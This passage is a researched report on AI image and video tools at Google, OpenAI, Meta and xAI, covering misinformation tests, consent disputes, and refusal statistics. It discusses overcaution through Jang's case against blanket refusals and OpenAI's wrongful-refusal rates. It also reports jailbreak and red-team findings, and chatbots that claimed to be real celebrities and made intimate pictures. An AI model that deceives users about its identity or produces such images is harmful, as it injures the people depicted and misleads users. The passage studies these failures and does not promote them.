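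Thirty requests are a small sample, but the result is still fairly informative. A model that refused just one in ten such requests would have had only about a 4% chance of fulfilling all 30. NewsGuard chose claims that lent themselves to pictures and did not test rival products with the same requests, so the test does not show that Google's safeguards were worse than its rivals'. Chomnalez and Rubinson point out that other companies had stricter rules. Midjourney, for instance, blocked all requests for pictures of Trump and Joe Biden before the 2024 election. Google could have blocked at least the best-known politicians.

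Briefly's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* quotes a reviewer who needed no clever wording to get the free version to make pictures of a second gunman at the Kennedy assassination and of the White House on fire. PetaPixel's *Google's Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) also found few safeguards against recreating a person's likeness.

Some of NewsGuard's pictures seem to conflict with Google's rules for the model. The Nano Banana Pro model card lists content that Google aims to prevent, including medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Yet the model produced a graph purporting to show that measles protects against cancer, and a fake CNN report that vaccines cause autism. Google could argue that a fake broadcast is not medical advice, but a viewer who believed it might be harmed in the same way.

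Google forbids users to mislead people about elections and government, but its output guidelines have no matching rule, and the ban applies only to users who intend to deceive. A satirist or a teacher could want the same political picture. Google relied instead on a visible mark in the corner and on SynthID, an invisible watermark that detection software can read. NewsGuard found that users could crop out the visible mark. SynthID helps only people who think to check for it and have the software.

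In three cases the model made the falsehood more persuasive by adding details that nobody had requested. When asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it supplied her name and invented an account for her. Google advertises the model's knowledge of the real world as a strength, but that knowledge also makes forgeries more convincing. The model card mentions "historically accurate scenes", which Gemini had got wrong in 2024.

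### Whether the embarrassment made Google looser

Google became more permissive about images of real people. In February 2024 it was tuning Gemini to avoid depicting them, and by November 2025 Nano Banana Pro was generating images of presidents on request. The embarrassment in between may explain the change. Raghavan had apologised for a model that refused too much, and Google's guidelines now state that the Gemini app should be "maximally helpful".

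The evidence does not show that the 2024 failure caused the later rules. No public document or statement from Google links the two, and the move into photo editing would have forced the company to allow real people anyway. Google also did not become permissive about everything. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its editor allowed about half as many edits to unsafe political images as OpenAI's did. The refusals in 2024 were a reason to loosen the filters, but the false history was a reason to test more before release.

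OpenAI, which had not been through anything like Gemini's embarrassment, relaxed its own rules on public figures in March 2025, several months before Nano Banana appeared.

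## OpenAI's looser rules for ChatGPT images and the Sora app

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model, built into its GPT-4o language model, and relaxed several of its rules for images. Unlike DALL·E 3, the new model could edit photos, so users could now alter pictures of people they knew. Six months later, OpenAI set much stricter rules about real people in Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos. But Sora's rules at launch gave little protection to dead celebrities or the owners of famous characters, and OpenAI had to change them within weeks.

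### What changed in March 2025

OpenAI had tried to block every picture of a public figure in DALL·E, but it now allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. These public figures got the same protection from sexual, violent and hateful pictures as anyone whose photo a user uploaded. OpenAI expected the change to help people who wanted pictures for teaching, satire or political argument.

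The company also became more permissive about hateful symbols, violence in art and fiction, and edits to people's physical traits. Joanne Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that, without clear guidelines, the model had refused to make someone in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. She thought these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian.

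OpenAI still banned erotic pictures, extremist propaganda and instructions for violence, and it said it had extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). ChatGPT refused to imitate living artists' styles, which OpenAI described as a cautious choice while it learned how artists used the tool.

OpenAI was strictest about children. ChatGPT would not edit an uploaded photo of a realistic-looking child or make a photorealistic picture of a public figure who was a minor, and users whom OpenAI believed to be under 18 faced further limits. The ban on editing was the kind of blanket refusal that Jang criticised elsewhere. It stopped parents from touching up family photos, and it could also affect younger-looking adults, because the upload classifier correctly labelled only 78% of photorealistic adults in OpenAI's test. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks because it judged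 the possible harm to children to be much worse.

### Jang's case against blanket refusals

Jang argued that people who write broad restrictions see only part of what they are forbidding, even though such rules feel safe and are easy to write. After each launch, OpenAI's staff discovered uses they had never imagined and others that seemed obvious in hindsight. She concluded that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create. When a picture made her colleagues uncomfortable, they tried to ask whether it could do real harm or only offended their taste.

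She also thought companies compare benefits and harms unfairly. Her colleagues would ask whether ChatGPT really needed to be better at memes when the same memes could hurt people. A joke between friends will always look trivial next to the worst thing somebody might do with the same tool, even if millions of people enjoy such jokes and very few abuse the tool that way. The downsides of caution are also easy to miss, because nobody can point to the cartoon or history lesson that a refusal prevented.

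Better technical controls made the looser rules more practical. If a filter can distinguish a swastika in a history lesson from one on a recruitment poster, OpenAI does not need to ban both. Jang expected the company to make some mistakes and correct them as it learned how people used the product. She did not regard such corrections as failures, and she denied that OpenAI was simply lowering its standards.

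Her argument works well for political pictures. A ban on depicting a president protects someone who has many other ways to respond to ridicule, and it denies his critics a way to mock him. Microsoft had shown how crude a cautious rule can be a year earlier, when it blocked the words "pro-choice" and "pro-life."

### People who never used ChatGPT

The argument is weaker when a user uploads a photo of a private person. Jang compared everyday benefits with "hypothetical worst-case scenarios", but people had already been using AI to undress women in photos for more than seven years. Her rules forbade such pictures, so this history is no objection to the rules as written, but it shows that the harm was a known risk. The woman in the photo would bear most of that harm, while the user got the benefit.

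If OpenAI's staff cannot foresee all the good uses of a tool, they probably cannot foresee all the bad ones either, which is also a reason for caution. OpenAI can tighten a rule that proves too loose, but people already depicted cannot get their privacy back. If a rule proves too strict, the user usually loses a picture that they can often make later or with another tool.

The opt-out does little to protect private people. Jang described it as a list for anyone the models could depict, whereas OpenAI's system card offered it to public figures. A list of names can stop ChatGPT from drawing an actor whom the user names, but it cannot stop someone from uploading a photo of a colleague without naming her. To enforce her objection, OpenAI would have to compare uploaded faces with a database of people who had opted out, which would create other privacy problems.

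Jang wanted the same policy for everyone so that OpenAI did not have to decide who was important enough for special treatment. This removed the special protection that public figures had under DALL·E. OpenAI could have allowed satire of politicians while being stricter about uploaded photos of private adults. That would have required judging who counted as a public figure, but newspapers and courts regularly make such judgements.

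OpenAI recognised part of the problem in the system card, where it acknowledged that users might find ways to bully someone that only the target would understand. It also invited people to report abuse through its help centre, but targets can't do that until they learn about the picture. For example, a classmate might edit a photo to make someone look heavier and pass it around, though that person might want the same edit to see how they would look after gaining weight. The bikini edits that users made with ChatGPT later in 2025 raised the same difficulty.

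### What OpenAI measured before launch

OpenAI tested the March 2025 safeguards with three sets of prompts. The first came from outside testers who tried to get forbidden images by any method they chose, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The second consisted of thousands of artificial conversations that OpenAI generated from its written policies, some with uploaded images. The third consisted of written prompts meant to reflect real use across the sensitive categories.

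An automatic grader counted how often the system produced something that broke OpenAI's policies and how often it refused a request the policies allowed. The first test used only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, and the second also let the chat model refuse. The table gives the failure rates in percent, and its last two rows cover parts of the outside testers' set.

| Test | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, chat refusals added | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, chat refusals added |
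|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' conversations | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Sexual content | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful content | 8.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 20.5 |

The chat model's refusals had the most effect on violent, abusive and hateful pictures, where they cut forbidden output by 3.8 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 12.2 points. For sexual content, the filters did nearly all of the blocking, and the model's refusals cut forbidden output by only 0.8 points, or about three of the 364 conversations in that test.

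The safeguards let through more forbidden output on the realistic prompts than on those designed to defeat them. OpenAI did not explain this. The realistic prompts may have included more borderline cases, which the filters tended to allow, and that would also fit the very low rate of wrongful refusals. OpenAI drew these prompts from sensitive categories, so the 7% figure does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT pictures. The prompts also contained only text, so OpenAI's most realistic test left out photo editing, one of the main new features.

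OpenAI published no results for the model with all safeguards switched off, so readers cannot tell how much the filters prevented. It also didn't separate sexual edits of real people from erotic pictures of invented ones. The grader could count a picture as a failure only if it broke OpenAI's policies. If those policies allowed a suggestive edit of a stranger's photo, the edit would pass even if the stranger objected. Readers therefore can't tell from a low failure rate whether the rules are too loose.

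OpenAI tested for the fault that had embarrassed Google a year earlier. It asked for people whose appearance was historically well defined, such as the founding fathers of the United States, and checked the images for accuracy. The new model matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. It also drew a wider range of people when the request left their appearance open, with white people making up 67% of the individuals, down from 90% with DALL·E 3. This suggests that Google's trade-off between variety and accuracy in 2024 was partly an engineering failure.

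### Sora and consent

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes videos with matching sound, along with an app where users could post their videos to a public feed. The app was invitation-only at first. OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

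OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) identified the misuse of people's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) as an important risk. Sora was not supposed to make videos of public figures from a written description. OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people and blocked all video uploads. Sora was meant to show real people only if they were users who had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo. These users recorded themselves in the app and chose who could use their likeness.

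Sora required a person's consent first, while ChatGPT let users depict public figures until they objected. Under Sora's rule, nobody could have altered the colleague's image in the party photo unless she had signed up and given permission. It would also have blocked many harmless edits, which may be why OpenAI did not apply it to ChatGPT. The company did not explain the difference. Video with a convincing voice is probably harder to dismiss as fake, and OpenAI also planned to show Sora's videos to other people in its own feed.

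OpenAI tested the safeguards by running red-teaming prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measuring how many of the forbidden videos its filters caught. The filters missed 1.6% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 4.0% of other sexual videos. They wrongly blocked 2.4% and 3.8% of the permitted videos in those categories. Violence had the highest miss rate, at 4.9%.

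These figures are easier to interpret than those for ChatGPT images because they give the share of forbidden videos that got through. But they may somewhat overstate how well the filters work. OpenAI used the testers' findings to adjust the filters, which may therefore have done better against these prompts than they would against tricks nobody had tried yet.

OpenAI published no figures for non-sexual impersonation, videos of dead people or copyrighted characters. Most of the early complaints about Sora were about these.

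### The reversals of October 2025

OpenAI chose an opt-out rule for copyright, telling film studios and talent agencies shortly before the launch that Sora could use their characters unless they objected. Users were soon posting videos of well-known cartoon characters. On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the company would give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for people's likenesses. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rights holders'.

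OpenAI almost certainly expected people to want videos of famous characters and studios to object. It had discussed the opt-out rule with the studios beforehand. It chose the rule deliberately and abandoned it almost as soon as people began using the app.

OpenAI's system card described a block on real people with no exception for dead public figures, but in practice the company allowed videos of historical figures. The dead cannot consent by recording a cameo, and OpenAI initially neither excluded them nor let someone else decide on their behalf. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., among others. In early October, Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, although she did not name the tool they had used.

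On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, and that representatives of other historical figures could ask it to exclude those figures. This was still an opt-out, so a family without an agent or a lawyer had to notice the videos and work out whom to contact, and relatives who never complained got no protection.

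There is a reasonable case for allowing some of these videos. Banning videos of all dead public figures would rule out a history lesson with Abraham Lincoln, and OpenAI mentioned the free speech interest in depicting historical figures when it announced the pause. The case is weaker for someone who died recently and whose children may see the video. OpenAI could have blocked videos of people who died recently by default and allowed older historical figures.

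The launch rules protected living people who had not agreed to appear, but Sora's filters failed to enforce them for the actor Bryan Cranston, and the app reproduced his voice and likeness. On 20 October, Cranston, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent organisations issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

Each of these changes followed pressure from people with lawyers, agents or a large audience. Someone whose former partner made a humiliating video of them would have had much less influence. Sora's rules, unlike ChatGPT's, did already protect the person shown, provided the filters worked.

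### The last months of Sora

The stricter copyright rule also gave OpenAI something to negotiate over, since companies that owned famous characters could now expect to be asked for permission. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*.

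OpenAI loosened the rule on photos of private people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to 23 March 2026, described letting users make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that the people in the photos had consented. An abusive user could make that declaration falsely, whereas cameo required the person depicted to take part.

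OpenAI partly compensated for this by filtering such videos more strictly than those made with cameo, which it had by then renamed "characters". SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI would set tighter limits on images of children or young-looking people, and would always watermark shared videos made from photos of people. The filters could reduce the worst abuse and the watermark could help viewers recognise a fake, but neither could establish whether the person in the photo had agreed.

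There was little time to see how well this worked, because OpenAI announced on 24 March, the day after the note's publication, that it was closing Sora. AP (2026) noted that the app had alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere, but OpenAI said it was closing the app to focus its work and free up computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reported that the app had also become less popular. In July, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) again gave computing costs as the reason for the closure.

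The complaints may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but there is no good evidence that they caused the closure. OpenAI let users animate other people's photos, which also suggests that it did not see the risk to real people as a reason to stop. Disney withdrew from its agreement and its planned investment.

The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the version used by outside developers, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks with a start-up that wanted to turn Sora into a professional film-making tool. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The two sides had not agreed terms.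 A film-making tool would presumably cause fewer problems involving classmates and former partners than a free social app, but it could still raise the questions about actors and characters.

### ChatGPT's image rules since 2025

Image-making in ChatGPT continued to grow. OpenAI launched its current image model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the model. The cards for the two previous versions, Images 2.0 in April and Images 2.5 in September, show how OpenAI's approach had changed since March 2025.

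Both cards put more emphasis on deepfakes. OpenAI warned in September that greater realism could allow more convincing political and sexual fakes of real people, and said such images broke its usage policies. This suggests that OpenAI had become more concerned about realistic fakes, which the new check on photos and prompts together was partly meant to catch. It doesn't necessarily reverse the decision to allow public figures, since a cartoon of a president need not deceive anyone.

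It is harder to tell what happened to the more specific rules of 2025, because both of OpenAI's 2026 cards omit the opt-out for public figures, the ban on editing photos of children and the refusal to imitate living artists. OpenAI had described the ban on editing children's photos as a rule for the launch and said it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. The cards do not show whether it had since allowed them.

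In April OpenAI also introduced a "thinking" mode for images, in which the model learned to turn a harmful request into a safe picture instead of carrying it out. On prompts designed to produce violations, 6.7% of the pictures made in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. But later checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures made in the thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in the ordinary mode. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so slightly under 1% of all pictures in each mode were both forbidden and undetected, OpenAI reported.

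This approach addresses Jang's objection to refusals, because the user at least gets a picture. But a user who asked for something permitted and got a toned-down version might be almost as annoyed as one who was refused. OpenAI did not report how often permitted requests were toned down.

In June, the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent pictures by slightly altering a harmless-looking prompt that had spread online, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

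The September card shows some improvement, but OpenAI noted that none of the differences in how many forbidden pictures reached the user was statistically significant. The overall rate fell from 1.64% to 1.09%. For prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual pictures, the success rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with the better of the two Images 2.5 models. These percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts, with four failures for the old model and one for the new.

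The test had no separate category for abuse of people's likenesses. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", together with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. The better model failed on 1.64% of the prompts in that group, and Images 2.0 on 2.08%. A reader cannot tell whether the models failed more or less often on fakes of real people than on the other prompts in the group.

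OpenAI also stopped publishing its rate of wrongful refusals. In 2025 it had reported both kinds of error, so readers could see how often the extra protection blocked legitimate requests. Without that rate, they cannot tell whether Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more. The omission is surprising because OpenAI had justified its looser rules by the harm that needless refusals do.

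Comparisons between cards are also risky because the tests may differ. With Images 2.0, about 0.9% of the prompts in OpenAI's April test led to a forbidden picture that the safeguards missed, compared with 1.64% in the September test. The model probably had not become worse, since different prompts or a different grading standard could easily explain the gap. OpenAI said in both cards that it had moved from matching pictures against categories of forbidden content towards judging the real risk of harm. That is close to what Jang had recommended, but it makes the results depend more on OpenAI's own view of what is harmful.

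OpenAI has strengthened one safeguard, the marking that records where ChatGPT's pictures came from. In March 2025, it attached only metadata, which people can remove by taking a screenshot. It added an invisible watermark in April 2026, and by September it was using SynthID, Google's watermark. This makes it easier to trace a fake after someone has found it, which matters more as the number of pictures grows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that users of its image models were making more than 3 billion pictures a week in September, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion by November. If one in a million of those broke the rules, that would be 4,000 pictures a week.

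## Meta's written content standards and its celebrity chatbots

OpenAI announced its looser rules on pictures of real people and defended them publicly, whereas Meta's rules became known in August 2025, when Reuters reviewed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's main chatbot, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine.

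The most permissive rules covered text and let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules on sexualised pictures of celebrities were fairly strict. Two weeks later, Meta's chatbots were found to be making such pictures, in violation of the company's own policy.

### The rules for pictures

The standards had separate entries for three requests for images of Taylor Swift. Meta AI was supposed to refuse to show her completely naked or with enormous breasts. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead draw her holding an enormous fish. The document included a sample picture of Swift clutching the fish to her chest, next to a topless picture labelled "unacceptable".

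Under Meta's standards, a disclaimer could make some text acceptable, but not a sexual picture. Meta AI could write an article falsely alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

Meta clearly expected people to ask for sexual pictures of celebrities, since its staff had written down typical requests and the right responses. But the entries Reuters described covered nudity and exaggerated bodies. Reuters mentioned no entry for underwear or swimwear, where the other companies' rules were also least clear.

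Meta was more relaxed about violence. If a user asked for children fighting, Meta AI could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. It could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it, and it could show people punching or kicking the elderly. The limit was roughly death or gore. Meta had decided in advance that some violent pictures were acceptable, whereas Shane Jones had reported such pictures at Microsoft as product faults.

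### Romantic chats with children

After Reuters sent its questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or role-play romance with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualised children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about and declined to share the new version of the standards.

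A senior lawyer or ethicist could easily approve a document of that length without checking every example. The standards also included a warning that they did not necessarily describe ideal answers. So the approval does not prove that each person who gave it had read and accepted the passages on children.

But the passages look deliberate. They allowed a chatbot to tell children they were attractive but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had apparently thought about where the limit should be and put it in the wrong place. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta that the mistake was "inexplicable" after so many departments had reportedly reviewed the document. Senator Josh Hawley, in the *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), demanded every draft and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had applied.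 The drafts could show whether the passages were there from the start or were a late addition that reviewers missed.

### Zuckerberg and the limits on chatbots

Four months before the Reuters story, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described how Meta loosened its rules for conversation. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to make misbehave than its rivals, but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was playing it too safe, according to people familiar with the episode. Meta made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play.

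Staff warned that this would let adults access sexualised characters who were supposed to be minors, and let minors access sexual role-play. Meta's own tests had also shown that its limits failed. One employee wrote that red-teaming had repeatedly produced inappropriate content within a few prompts, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

The Journal reported that Zuckerberg complained again in autumn 2024 about strict limits on the chatbots. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. He reportedly vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers but, after a long internal campaign, agreed to keep registered teenagers away from user-made chatbots. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. It called the Journal's tests manipulative and said they did not reflect how most people used the product.

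Much of this account came from unnamed people, but a court case later made some of Meta's internal messages public. New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta for allegedly failing to protect children from sexual material and sexual propositions on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, the state filed emails and messages about the chatbots, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written two years earlier that letting adults have romantic AI characters who were under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it.

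According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether the company wanted its companions to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers, and predicted a backlash.

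Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters who were under 18. One message from February 2024 supports him on both points. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so they all depend on how colleagues understood or reported his views, and a manager who wants to end an argument has an obvious reason to say that the chief executive has already decided.

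The messages therefore support the Journal's claim that Zuckerberg wanted fewer limits for adults, but they suggest he was less indifferent to children's safety than the state alleged. They also weaken Meta's explanation for the passages in the standards. In March 2024, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. If Meta was building such chatbots, a rule that permitted romance with minors but prohibited more explicit talk probably reflected company policy at the time, even if Meta later regretted it.

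Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in spring 2026, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). The Los Angeles case was about addictive design, and the New Mexico case was about child safety across Meta's platforms, a much broader issue than its chatbots. The verdicts do not settle who approved the content standards or why.

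All the decisions attributed to Zuckerberg were about conversation and access to the chatbots. Neither the Journal nor Reuters' account of the court filing reports that he asked for looser rules on pictures. But Meta's companions could also send "selfies", and a user who has been flirting with a chatbot is fairly likely to ask for one.

### Chatbots posing as celebrities

At the end of August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used celebrities' names and likenesses without permission, including those of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users built many of them with Meta's chatbot tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift (Reuters, via KSL, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*).

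During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities and routinely made sexual advances. When testers asked the adult characters for intimate pictures of themselves, the chatbots produced photorealistic images of the celebrities in bathtubs or posing suggestively in lingerie. Users had also made public chatbots of child celebrities. When asked for a picture at the beach, one based on a 16-year-old film actor produced a lifelike shirtless image of him.

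Stone said that Meta's tools should not have made intimate pictures of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. He said Meta allowed pictures of public figures but prohibited "nude, intimate or sexually suggestive imagery", and he blamed the lingerie pictures on a failure to enforce that policy. This is more convincing than his explanation for the chats with children, because the standards Reuters had seen earlier in the month already told Meta AI to refuse or deflect sexual requests about Swift.

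It was still a bad failure, because the testers got intimate pictures just by asking for them. Neither Meta nor Reuters explained why the safeguards missed the pictures, but the design of the chatbots may have contributed. Someone talking to a chatbot called Taylor Swift can ask for a picture of "you", and an input filter that checks for a celebrity's name next to sexual words would miss that request. An output classifier could still have detected a woman in lingerie. To block the picture, Meta would then have needed either a stricter limit for characters based on real people than for invented ones, or a ban on all such pictures.

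Meta had also chosen to allow the characters themselves. Its rules banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said that celebrity chatbots were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies. Some had no label. Even with one, a chatbot that flirts in a singer's name and sends realistic pictures of her is hard to see as parody, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that California's exceptions for work transformed into something new would cover it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA worried that stalkers might become attached to a chatbot that claimed to be the real person.

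Users had interacted with the product leader's chatbots more than 10 million times, according to figures the chatbots displayed. That total covers everything she made, including invented characters such as a dominatrix, and one person can account for many interactions, so it does not show how many people talked to the fake Swifts. Stone said she had made them for product testing, but they were open to the public, and a test with that much use is hard to distinguish from a release. Her chatbots also show that someone responsible for the product knew celebrity chatbots were possible, though not necessarily that they would produce intimate pictures.

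Meta removed her chatbots shortly after Reuters began trying them. Shortly before the story appeared, it deleted about a dozen celebrity chatbots, some labelled as parodies and some not. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

Meta already had warning of a closely related problem. It had paid celebrities, including the actors Judi Dench and Kristen Bell and the wrestler John Cena, for the use of their voices, and had assured them that it would keep the voices out of sexual conversations. The Journal found in early 2025 that the chatbots used the voices in such conversations anyway, even with a tester who claimed to be 14. Meta then sharply restricted explicit audio in the licensed voices, but four months later, celebrities who had no contract with Meta were still appearing in sexual role-play and in pictures.

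### Muse Image and the return of the consent problem

Meta's next changes mostly concerned teenagers' conversations with AI. In October 2025 it announced that it would apply limits modelled on the PG-13 film rating to these chats (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. These measures did little to protect adults whose faces appeared in other people's pictures.

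On 7 July 2026, Meta released a new image model, Muse Image, in its Meta AI app and in parts of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Decoder reported that it ranked second to OpenAI's model, for both making and editing pictures, on a site where people compare images. Users could also put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by tagging the account, and Meta AI would fetch the photos itself.

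Meta did not notify the people pictured, and anyone with a public account who objected had to find the setting and opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta said the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. If they worked, these protections would have prevented the worst abuse, but they would not have helped people who did not want strangers making any pictures of them, which was the critics' main objection. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get people's consent first. SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the campaign group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

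Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had wanted to offer a creative tool while giving people control over their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark".

Meta had good reason to expect this reaction. Its own celebrity chatbots had caused a scandal over consent less than a year earlier, and OpenAI's opt-out rule for copyrighted characters in Sora had lasted only days. Meta's feature also went further than ChatGPT's photo editing because, as with Grok on X, users didn't have to find a photo of the target.

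The withdrawal restored that step but left photo editing in place. Muse Image can still combine several photos and change details that the user circles, so someone can save a picture from Instagram and upload it for editing. Whether the tool then produces a sexual picture depends on Meta's protections. There is some evidence that Meta can make these work, since its model refused the requests in Reuters' 2026 test.

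The company's rules for text remain much looser. In September, Meta launched a personal AI agent, also called Muse, that can carry out tasks in other services (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Its terms require users to be at least 18 and prohibit NCII and CSAM, according to 林 (2026), *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*. In October, a WIRED reporter found that the agent would write sexually explicit messages on request. Meta defended this, saying adults could choose to have such conversations and that it did not block lawful adult behaviour.

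That position is reasonable for invented characters but harder to defend when the character is a real person. In *No One Is Like This*, Cole (2026) reported on Vanniall, an adult performer who posed as one of her own fans to see how Muse would respond. Muse agreed to play her at a convention and to send pictures. It refused at first to make her agree to anything sexual, explaining that the limits she set in her professional work were not consent to the role-play. But it agreed to create a "fictional" character indistinguishable from her, and with light prompting it engaged in an explicit role-play in which that character accepted every advance.

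IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) says the same investigation found that Muse also generated images resembling real women. Those images were not necessarily intimate, so this does not prove that Meta's ban on intimate images failed again. But like the celebrity chatbots of 2025, Muse combined sexual conversation in a real woman's name with pictures of her on request, and Vanniall had never agreed to either.

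## Grok's image tools before December 2025

Meta banned intimate pictures of real people and treated those its chatbots made as enforcement failures. xAI had a similar ban, but it also promoted Grok as having fewer restrictions than rival chatbots. Grok began generating images in August 2024, using another company's model. A year later, its tools included a video generator with a "spicy" setting, which produced a video of Taylor Swift undressed for a reporter who had not asked for nudity.

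### A borrowed model in Grok-2

xAI first offered pictures in a test version of Grok-2 for people who paid for X. They came from Flux, a text-to-image model by a start-up called Black Forest Labs. The start-up had launched only that month and seemed to have given Flux few of the safeguards its competitors used, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024).

Reporters could easily get Grok to make political fakes. Less than three months before the 2024 US presidential election, Grok produced what looked like security camera footage of people stuffing ballot boxes for NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). ChatGPT refused the same request. Grok also drew Donald Trump and Kamala Harris holding guns, and it drew a Nazi, though it would not draw an armed member of the Ku Klux Klan.

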